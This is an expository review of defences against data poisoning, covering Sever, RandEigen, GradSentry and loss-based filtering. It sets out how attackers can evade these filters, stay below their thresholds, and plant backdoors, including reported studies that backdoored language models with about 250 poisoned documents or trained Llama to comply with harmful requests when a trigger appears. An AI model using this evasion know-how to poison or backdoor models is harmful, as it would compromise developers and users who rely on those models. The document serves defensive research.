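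*Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gives a robust mean estimator that reads the data once and uses memory only slightly more than proportional to the dimension d. Earlier efficient methods stored the whole dataset, which had to contain at least about d examples, so their memory grew at least as d². The streaming result extends to robust stochastic optimisation, where each new estimate needs newly computed gradients because the gradients change with the parameters.

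### What random projection preserves

The program uses random projection to shorten each gradient before storing it. It multiplies every gradient by the same d-by-k matrix A, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k, and keeps only the k resulting numbers. The filter can work entirely on these short vectors because it only has to decide which examples to remove. Storing A would take 4 terabytes for a billion parameters and k = 1,000, so the program has to regenerate it in pieces from a random seed.

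The projection approximately preserves the length of any given vector, with a typical error of about 2% when k = 1,000. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a k of order (log n)/a² is enough to preserve all distances between n points with a relative error of at most a, whatever the original dimension.

A projection that preserves distances can still lose the top singular vector. Suppose clean gradients have variance 1 in each of a billion directions. Projecting them onto 1,000 directions keeps the total variance at about a billion, so each projected direction has a variance of about a million. If an attacker places 1% of the gradients at distance 100 in one direction, the mean shifts by 1, but the attack adds a variance of only about 99. When projecting from d to k dimensions, random differences in clean variance between the projected directions are on the order of √(d/k), which is 1,000 here,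 so the top singular vector points where the clean variance happens to be largest.

In this example, the attack becomes detectable only when it adds a variance of more than about √(d/k). At ε = 1%, an attacker can therefore hide a shift of about 3.2 standard deviations, even with unlimited examples. Without projection, Sever's proof limits the shift to 0.78 standard deviations. The hidden shift grows as the fourth root of d when k is fixed, so the guarantee now depends on dimension.

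Real gradients are spread less evenly. In general, the threshold is about the square root of the sum of the squared variances divided by k. If all the clean variance lay in 100 directions with variance 1 each, the threshold would be about 0.3, and projection would do little harm. The small image classifier that Nicolas and colleagues measured falls between these two cases, with about a hundred large eigenvalues and many smaller ones of similar size. Whether projection is safe therefore depends on the model.

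### RandEigen

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, built a filter called RandEigen around random projection. They designed it both for ordinary training on a single dataset and for federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, compute gradients on their own data and a server averages them. Most of their tests use the federated setting, where each row of the matrix is a client's gradient instead of an example's. RandEigen filters at every training step. The procedure is:

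1. Project the n gradients to k = 100 · log d dimensions. For a model with 262,000 parameters, k is about 1,250.
2. Find the top eigenvector and eigenvalue of the projected covariance matrix with the power method.
3. Stop if the top eigenvalue differs from the previous round's by no more than 0.001%.
4. Stop if no more than (1 − 5ε)n gradients remain.
5. Otherwise, remove each gradient independently, with probability equal to its absolute projection onto the eigenvector divided by the largest absolute projection. Return to step 2, for at most 2εn rounds.
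6. Average the original, unprojected gradients of the survivors.

Step 3 replaces the threshold of 12σ², so the user has to supply ε instead of the variance of clean gradients, as with the version of Sever that removes a fixed fraction. It assumes that the top eigenvalue stops falling once it reaches the clean level.

Step 3 probably doesn't end the procedure often. Every round removes at least the gradient with the largest projection, and with 100 gradients, losing one usually changes the top eigenvalue by far more than 0.001%. RandEigen then continues until it reaches one of the limits that depend on ε. On normally distributed clean data, the average absolute projection is about 0.8 standard deviations and the largest of 8,000 is about 4, so each round deletes roughly 20% of the data. With ε = 10%, the procedure may delete half the dataset before step 4 stops it. At ε = 20%, the value in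 most of the reported tests, (1 − 5ε)n is zero, so step 4 gives no protection.

Step 5 also differs from Sever by using the absolute projection instead of its square, which weakens the filter. Centred projections add up to zero, so if all the planted gradients lie on one side of the mean, the projections of the clean gradients must cancel theirs. The absolute projections of the clean gradients then add up to at least as much as those of the planted ones, so the filter removes at least as many clean gradients as planted ones on average. In the earlier example with 9,000 clean points and 1,000 outliers at distance 15, the first round removes all the outliers but also about 1,040 clean points, compared with about 160 clean points if it used squared projections.

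### RandEigen's guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove that, for ε up to 1/12 and before projection enters the analysis, the expected error of the average is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ,

where σ² is the largest variance of the clean gradients in any direction. They describe this as near-optimal because it doesn't depend on d and is a constant for any fixed ε. But the factor grows as ε shrinks, whereas the best possible error is of order σ√ε. An appendix announces a bound of order √ε and then derives the same factor with 1/ε.

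| ε | RandEigen's bound | Sever's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8,953σ | 0.24σ |
| 1% | 903σ | 0.78σ |
| 3% | 307σ | 1.51σ |

A smaller attack can't do more harm than a larger one, so the table reflects the proof more than the algorithm. The proof shows that removal favours outliers only once the mean has moved further than 2δ/ε + δ, where δ = √20 · σ. At that distance nearly all the clean gradients lie on the same side of the mean, which is what a filter based on absolute projections needs. But the bound is a very weak guarantee. At ε = 1%, discarding long gradients limits the shift to about ε√d · σ, which is below the bound of 903σ for any model with fewer than about 8 billion parameters.

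The analysis of the projection step also has a gap. To show that the projected data have the right top eigenvector, Lee and colleagues prove that an eigenvector equation holds on average over the random choice of A. But each entry of A is as likely to be positive as negative, so both sides of the averaged equation are zero for any direction. They also prove that projection roughly preserves each gradient's component along the top eigenvector, but this result doesn't account for the clean variance from all the other directions, which hides the attack in the example with a billion dimensions.

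### Speed

RandEigen was about 15 times faster than an earlier filter at d = 1,000 and over 300 times faster above d = 8,000. The earlier filter builds the full covariance matrix and computes all its eigenvectors, which takes on the order of d³ operations. Sever computes only the top singular vector, so these figures don't show that RandEigen is faster than Sever.

Lee and colleagues call RandEigen the first method with a dimension-independent error that runs in time close to nd, but two theoretical results achieved this earlier. Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge did so for fixed ε in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018), with a running time that grows as a power of 1/ε. Dong, Hopkins and Li removed the running time's dependence on ε and kept the optimal error rate in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019).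 Their algorithm builds on the same filtering framework, as Diakonikolas and Kane note in their survey.

Projection also saves less arithmetic than it seems to. Reducing n gradients from d to k dimensions takes ndk multiplications, as many as k/2 steps of the power method on the full gradients. But the program projects the gradients only once, and can then run many rounds on the short vectors with little computation.

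With only 100 gradients, the outlier scores can be computed exactly, without projection. They depend only on the inner products between centred gradients, which fit in a 100-by-100 matrix. Computing that matrix takes about a twelfth of the arithmetic of projecting to 1,250 dimensions. Projection is useful when both the number of gradients and the number of parameters are large, which is true of Sever on a large dataset but not of the federated tests.

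### Tests of RandEigen

The image tests used 100 clients and 100 training steps to train a convolutional network with about 262,000 parameters on MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The language test used 20 clients and 20 steps to fine-tune BERT, a model with about 134 million parameters, to classify the sentiment of sentences. The table shows results when 20% of the clients were malicious. The "chunked filter" is the earlier method, which saves memory by splitting each gradient into pieces of 1,000 numbers and filtering each piece separately.

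| Attack | Measure | No defence | Chunked filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two backdoors, images | attack success | 20–35% | 3–14% | 3–14% |
| Targeted errors, images | attack success | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Trimmed-mean attack, MNIST | accuracy | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| HiDRA, MNIST | accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Backdoor, BERT | attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| HiDRA, BERT | accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

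Without an attack, RandEigen did not reduce accuracy on images and reduced it by 2 percentage points on BERT. It took 1.6 to 2.8 seconds per step, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for the chunked filter and about 0.01 seconds or less for ordinary averaging.

RandEigen's clearest advantage is against HiDRA, an attack that exploits chunking by planting a small shift in every piece, each just below the filter's threshold. These shifts add up. A network with 262,000 parameters has 262 pieces, so the total shift can be about 16 times what one piece allows. RandEigen prevents this by filtering the whole vector at once. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HiDRA is tuned to the sharp threshold of the older filters, so its failure is weak evidence of how RandEigen would perform against an attacker who knows its rules.

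Two further tests on MNIST used a single training set with less than 5% of it poisoned, which is closer to Sever's setting. In gradient matching, the attacker alters images so that their gradients push the model towards a chosen mistake. RandEigen reduced this attack's success rate from 87.0% to 4.2%, while accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.1%. It reduced the success rate of a subpopulation attack from 93.0% to 3.1%, while accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.5%. In both cases, the poisoned examples' gradients were clear outliers along the top direction.

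These results are much better than Sever's on neural networks, but the attacks, models and datasets all differ. RandEigen also filters at every step, so it can act before the network fits the planted examples and their gradients shrink. No test compared it with Sever or used a model with billions of parameters.

### Decomposing one gradient at a time

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the large matrix. Its filter checks language-model fine-tuning data for backdoor examples before training begins. It uses singular values of gradients but, unlike Sever, doesn't compare examples with one another.

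Sever flattens each example's gradient into one long row, stacks the rows and looks for a direction that many examples share. GradSentry keeps an example's gradient as a matrix. It uses only the model's output matrix, which turns the final internal representation into a score for every word piece in the vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, this matrix has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and the gradient has the same shape. GradSentry keeps the first eighth of the rows and columns, computes the 16 largest singular values and divides them by their sum to get shares p_1, …, p_16. The example's score is the normalised entropy,

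−(1/log 16) · Σ_j p_j log p_j.

The score is 0 if one singular value dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher. They plot the distribution of scores and place a cutoff in the valley between its two peaks, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley. Because they score each example independently, poisoned examples do not have to be a minority for the method to work.

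The main GradSentry experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets with four kinds of trigger and 10% poisoned data. Undefended models gave the attacker's output in 50% to 99.5% of triggered tests. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack never succeeded after filtering. It also found every poisoned example when their share of the data varied from 1% to 90%.

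GradSentry also removed some clean data. On the WebQA dataset, 42% to 46% of the examples it removed were clean, although accuracy changed little. When the data contained no poison, it discarded about 11% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other three datasets. Two older methods based on clustering also reduced the attack's success to zero or nearly zero in all 16 combinations. GradSentry's advantages are therefore mainly its speed and its performance on small datasets and at very high or low shares of poison, where clustering failed.

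Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, including computing the gradient. At that rate, a million examples would take between 6 and 14 hours on one processor, and the program would need to store only one score per example.

### Is GradSentry measuring the length of the answer?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to the fact that a poisoned example must teach both the normal task and the trigger, which spreads its gradient over more directions. Answer length may be a simpler explanation. The gradient of the output matrix is a sum with one term per predicted token, and each term has only one nonzero singular value. Fine-tuning usually counts the loss only on the answer. If so, an answer with T tokens gives at most T nonzero singular values and a score of at most log T/log 16. A two-token answer cannot score above 0.25, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to exceed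 0.7.

Every attack lengthened the answer by about a dozen tokens by appending the same invitation to click a malicious link, so high entropy may just mean a long answer. The paper's comparison of weight matrices fits this explanation. In the last layer, the matrices whose gradients come only from positions where the model predicts the answer separated poisoned from clean examples with F1 scores of about 99% (F1 combines the share of poison found with the share of removals that were correct). The matrix that computes attention keys also receives gradients from the question, and its F1 score was only 19%, though the matching matrix for attention values reached 92%.

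A test with long clean answers and a short malicious one would help settle the question. An attack that changes "yes" to "no" adds no tokens, so GradSentry might miss it. Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and mixes in ordinary text. GradSentry still found every poisoned example, but the attacker kept the long phrase. Sever has a different weakness. It needs the planted gradients to point in a similar direction, but it doesn't depend on the length of the answers.

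### A cheaper score: the loss

A filter that scores examples by loss doesn't need to compute a gradient for each one. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) analyse a simple filter of this kind in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*. At each training step, it draws k examples at random, computes their losses, keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses, picks one of those at random and updates the model with its gradient. Each step requires k loss evaluations and one gradient, and examples filtered out at one step can be drawn again later.

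Diakonikolas and colleagues found that planted examples often have low losses, so the method needs a strong assumption. The main theorem requires all clean examples to share one parameter value w* at which each has zero loss and zero gradient. In regression, this means clean responses contain no noise. The clean losses must also be convex, and their average over any large enough group must be strongly convex. All losses must be smooth, and planted losses can't be negative.

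Under these assumptions, a planted example with a low loss can do only limited harm. Clean losses shrink towards zero as w approaches w*, and so does the cutoff. If a nonnegative loss f has a gradient that changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2L · f(w).

An example that passes the cutoff therefore has a small gradient, unless its L is large. In the earlier regression example with x = 100 and a prediction error of 0.1, L is 10,000, so the gradient can have length 10 even though the loss is only 0.005. The theorem covers such examples only if the clean losses curve strongly enough to outweigh them.

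When the conditions hold, the parameters converge to w*, with no remaining error from the poison. This doesn't contradict the lower limit of order σ√ε, because every clean gradient is zero at w*, which makes σ zero there. With noisy data, Haddock and colleagues expect the method to stop improving at some distance from w*.

The sample at each step must also be large. If the dataset contains s planted examples, the theorem requires both qk and (1 − q)k to exceed s. With a million examples, 1% of them planted, and q = 0.5, each step requires evaluating more than 20,000 losses to choose a single example. A second theorem allows small samples if the filter rarely selects a planted example. For example, if every planted loss is higher than every clean one, a filter with q = 0.5 and samples of 20 selects a planted example less than once in 10,000 steps. An attacker can break that condition by planting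 examples with low loss.

The experiments used only 200 examples and three or four parameters, and the data was corrupted at random by adding large errors to responses or flipping labels. Quantile filtering generally beat ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It also beat always choosing the example with the lowest loss, which stalled when applied to the whole dataset because it kept selecting examples that the model already fitted. The best q was close to the clean share of the data, so the user again needs a good estimate of ε. The main tests set q to exactly the clean share and drew all 200 examples at each step. The first theorem doesn't cover these tests because it requires (1 − q)k to be larger than s, and here the two are equal.

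## What harm can the filter miss, and what good data can it remove?

Sever's guarantee limits only the average gradient of the clean loss. An attacker can still cause as much shift as the guarantee allows, or do harm that hardly changes the clean loss. The filter can also delete honest examples, because a rare group with unusual gradients gets the same scores as a planted group.

### The shift an attacker can keep

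The threshold version of Sever removes nothing until the variance along the top singular vector passes 12σ², and an attacker who knows σ can stay just below that. If clean gradients have variance σ² in every direction and the planted ones all sit at one point, they can add about 11σ², which allows a shift of

s ≈ σ√(11ε).

At ε = 1% this is 0.33σ. The random cutoff gives no protection here, because Sever draws it only when the average score exceeds the threshold.

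The attacker can shift the gradient by at most this amount, s. Training stops where the clean gradient and the shift cancel, so the damage depends on the curvature ξ of the clean loss in the direction the attacker chooses. The parameters move by s/ξ and the clean loss rises by s²/(2ξ). The table uses σ = 1 and ε = 1%.

| Curvature | Distance the parameters move | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|
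| 1 | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 5.6 |

The attack works best in a direction where the loss is nearly flat. In linear regression, the curvature along an input feature is the average square of that feature, so the loss is nearly flat along a feature that is usually close to zero.

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) showed in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* that the permitted shift is a serious weakness of high-dimensional aggregation as practitioners deploy it. Lee and colleagues responded with RandEigen, a randomised filter with no preset threshold for an attacker to stay below, but they did not test it against an attack tuned to its rules.

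Removing the threshold can reduce the budget but not eliminate it, because the proved lower bound of σ√ε (0.10σ at ε = 1%) also applies to randomised methods.

Sever's bound still limits the shift. With a billion parameters and ε = 1%, a filter that discards long gradients allows a shift of about 316σ, while Sever, given enough examples, allows at most 0.78σ.

### A backdoor can leave the clean loss unchanged

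An attacker who wants a backdoor needs none of this budget after training. For example, suppose a linear regression predicts w·x + ut, where the extra input t is the trigger and is 0 in every clean example. The attacker plants examples with x = 0, t = 1 and response B.

The clean loss does not depend on u, so the least-squares fit sets u = B and gives w the same value it would have with clean data alone. Predictions on ordinary inputs do not change, but adding the trigger to any input raises the prediction by B. Every planted example has zero error at this fit, so its gradient is zero and it has no effect on the average gradient. Sever returns the model, and its guarantee holds because the planted examples do not increase the clean loss. The attacker needs only one planted example and can make B arbitrarily large.

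A guarantee that covers only the loss on clean data cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in that data.

Filtering at every training step helps only if the planted gradients are large enough at the start. At u = 0 each planted gradient has length B along u, and together they add a variance of about εB². With ε = 10⁻⁵, B can reach about 1,100σ before the variance along u passes 12σ². A gradient step of size 1 then moves u by only ε(B − u), but no clean gradient moves it back, so the steps accumulate. After 100,000 steps, u has covered 63% of the distance to B. Lee and colleagues, whose defence limits the bias in each update, acknowledge that an attack might bias each step only a little and still reach its goal.

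A ridge penalty of ½λu² makes the attack harder. To hold u at a chosen value, the planted examples must offset the penalty's gradient, so each needs a gradient of length λu/ε. Together they add a variance of λ²u²/ε, which makes a smaller planted group easier to detect. But for λ = 0.001, ε = 10⁻⁵ and u = 1, the added variance is only 0.1, so the filter would miss it whenever σ is above about 0.09.

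Many known backdoors disturb the gradients, and the filter works against those. Lee and colleagues adapted an attack that edits a trained model's parameters directly. In their version, malicious participants in federated learning edited the shared model at every step and sent back the resulting gradients. These gradients were clear outliers. With 20% of participants malicious, RandEigen reduced the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 2.4%, while accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.4%. Lee and colleagues also cite an attack that makes poisoned examples statistically indistinguishable from clean ones in a network's internal representations. They say defences of this kind would fail if an attacker could do the same with gradients.

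### How few documents does a backdoor need?

The linear model needs only one planted example, but real language models need more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

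The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of planted examples needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of a model fine-tuned without poison.

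These results are a problem for any guarantee stated in terms of ε, because a tighter bound may not mean better protection. When the poisoned share ε falls from 1% to 0.00016%, Sever's bound on the clean gradient shrinks from 0.78σ to about 0.01σ, but the backdoor works just as well.

### Would the filter notice such a small group?

Souly and colleagues did not test gradient filters, so the answer has to be calculated. If ε = 10⁻⁵, the planted gradients must lie roughly 1,100σ from the mean in one direction to raise the variance above 12σ². In a model with a billion parameters, a typical clean gradient has a length of about 32,000σ if clean gradients have variance σ² in every direction. A planted gradient can therefore extend 1,000σ in the attacker's direction without being filtered out and still be far shorter than a typical clean one.

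With the same numbers, planted gradients as long as clean ones would set off the filter if only about 3.5% of their length lay along a common direction. The gradients of documents with the same trigger and the same kind of continuation might well overlap that much.

But this sensitivity requires about d/ε examples, or 10¹⁴ here, to satisfy Sever's mean condition. With a million examples, the largest variance in a clean sample is about 1,060σ² by chance alone, so the threshold has to rise to about 12,800σ² to accept clean data. To exceed it, the ten planted examples would have to lie about 35,000σ from the mean, which is more than the length of a typical clean gradient. All ten could therefore have identical gradients of ordinary length, shift the average by 0.32σ and stay below the threshold. The version of Sever that removes a fixed fraction would still catch them, because they would determine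 the top direction and get the highest scores.

The filter has a better chance with the 13-billion-parameter model. Its training text equals about 155 million documents of the poisoned documents' average length. By the same calculation, the 250 planted gradients would trigger the filter if they had a common component about a quarter as long as an ordinary gradient. Nobody has measured whether they do. The calculation also assumes equal variance in every direction, but real gradients vary much more in some directions than in others, which raises σ and lets the filter miss more.

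Defenders have other ways to respond:

- **Partial removal may be enough.** Since 100 documents failed to install the backdoor, a filter that found 150 of the 250 might stop it. A list twice as long as the number of planted documents would contain only 500 entries, few enough for people to read. The difficulty is ranking the right 500 first among 155 million.
- **Further training on clean data.** In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. At least 1,700 more steps of clean training slowly weakened it, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training.
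- **Filtering representations.** At ε = 10⁻⁵, the proof for the method of Tran and colleagues would require the planted group to be about 775 standard deviations away. The method worked at much smaller distances in practice, but with planted shares of roughly 5% to 10% of a class.

Souly and colleagues also argue that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

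### Harm to one group of people

The guarantee limits the average loss on clean data, so it gives some protection if an attacker targets a group that appears in that data. If the group makes up a share α of the clean data and the average excess loss is E, the group's own loss can rise by at most E/α, as long as the loss on everyone else does not fall. For a group of 1%, that is 100 times the average. The bound grows without limit as α approaches zero, so the guarantee gives no protection against a trigger that never appears in clean data.

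*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* measured how uneven the harm can be without a defence. The attack added one mislabelled image for each real image in a chosen group of CIFAR-10 training images. Accuracy fell by an average of 62 percentage points in the five worst-hit groups and by about 1.3 points on other images. In census data, a stronger attack on Black women whose education ended with high school lowered the model's accuracy for them from 91.4% to 76.7%.

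### When the filter removes an honest minority

The outlier score does not account for who supplied an example or why. Suppose an honest group makes up a share α of the data, and its mean gradient is a distance D from the majority's along v. If both groups have variance 1 in every direction, the average score over all examples is 1 + α(1 − α)D², the same as for a planted group of that size and distance. With α = 1% and D = 50, the average is 25.75. Whether the filter removes any examples depends on σ. If the user counts the minority as clean data, σ² must be at least 25.75, so the threshold is at least 309 and the filter removes nothing.

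If the user estimates σ² from a sample without the minority, σ² is about 1 and the threshold is 12. The filter then removes, on average, about nine tenths of a 100-person minority in the first round. At this threshold, a minority triggers the filter once D exceeds √(11/(α(1 − α))), which is 11 for a minority of 10%, 33 for 1% and 105 for 0.1%.

But raising the threshold to 309 to protect the minority also lets an attacker who controls 1% of the data shift the average in some other direction by about 1.8 instead of 0.33.

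The fixed-fraction version has no threshold, so it removes examples even from data that nobody has attacked. With 10,000 examples, a minority of 1% at distance 6 would have an average score of about 36, while the highest majority score would be about 15. If the top singular vector points towards the minority and the user assumes ε = 5%, the first round removes 2.5% of the data, probably including the whole minority.

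Two proved results confirm that the filter can remove a group whether or not its examples are honest. The separation lemma of Tran and colleagues applies to any two groups with bounded variance. If a group making up 1% of the data is about 24.5 standard deviations from the rest, some cutoff on the projections catches at least 99% of the group and at most 1% of the other examples. Sever's proof allows the filter to delete up to about 10εn good examples. At ε = 1%, that is about 10% of the data, so the filter could remove all of an honest group that makes up 5% without violating the theorem.

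The filter is most likely to remove good data from minority groups that the model predicts badly. A minority group that the model already fits well has small gradients and therefore low scores. If the filter removes examples from a badly predicted group, that group has even less influence on the next fit.

### Evidence that this happens

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* gives the most direct demonstration, though on a very small dataset. The dataset had three artificial groups of 20 points each, and the attack added 30 mislabelled points to one of them. A logistic regression model learned the false label for that group. TRIM, a filter that keeps low-loss examples, then removed the group's real points and kept the planted ones, which made the damage worse. The paper reports similar results for Sever. However, planted points made up a third of the data, far more than Sever's guarantee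 covers.

The same work also tested the representation filter of Tran and colleagues on photographs of faces. The filter removed 15% of the training data but found only 45% of the planted images. The targeted group's error rate rose by 22 percentage points without filtering and by 29 with it. Removing clean images of that group would explain the larger increase, but the published figures do not show which clean images the filter removed.

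When there is no attack, RandEigen slightly lowers accuracy, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the removal of unusual clean gradients. But this loss is averaged over all test examples, so a group that makes up 1% of them could lose all its accuracy and lower the average by at most one percentage point. Filtering also seems to have removed natural outliers from the drug data used by Diakonikolas and colleagues. These may have been measurement errors or rare compounds with valid data.

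### Can a better algorithm tell the two apart?

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* proves a limit for data made up of k separate groups and learners that decide about each group only from that group's examples. For any dataset of n examples, an attack that plants at most n/k points makes every such learner more likely than not to return a different model from the one it would have learned on clean data. With 1,000 groups, n/k is 0.1% of the data. Intuitively, once a group contains as many false labels as true ones, the learner can't tell from the group's data which label is right.

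The theorem covers nearest-neighbour methods and some mixture models. The case for applying it to neural networks rests on indirect evidence, and the measured attacks were weaker than the theorem suggests. No group's accuracy fell to zero, even with two planted examples for every real one.

The theorem also covers only automatic defences, so a person with outside knowledge can do better. The paper suggests a carefully labelled validation set with enough examples from each group to reveal a drop in that group's accuracy. If the user knows the groups in advance, centring the gradients within each one, as Sever does for classes, would also stop the filter from penalising a group for its distance from the majority. But an attacker could then hide poisoned examples by marking them all as members of a small group, and the damage would show only if the validation set included that group.
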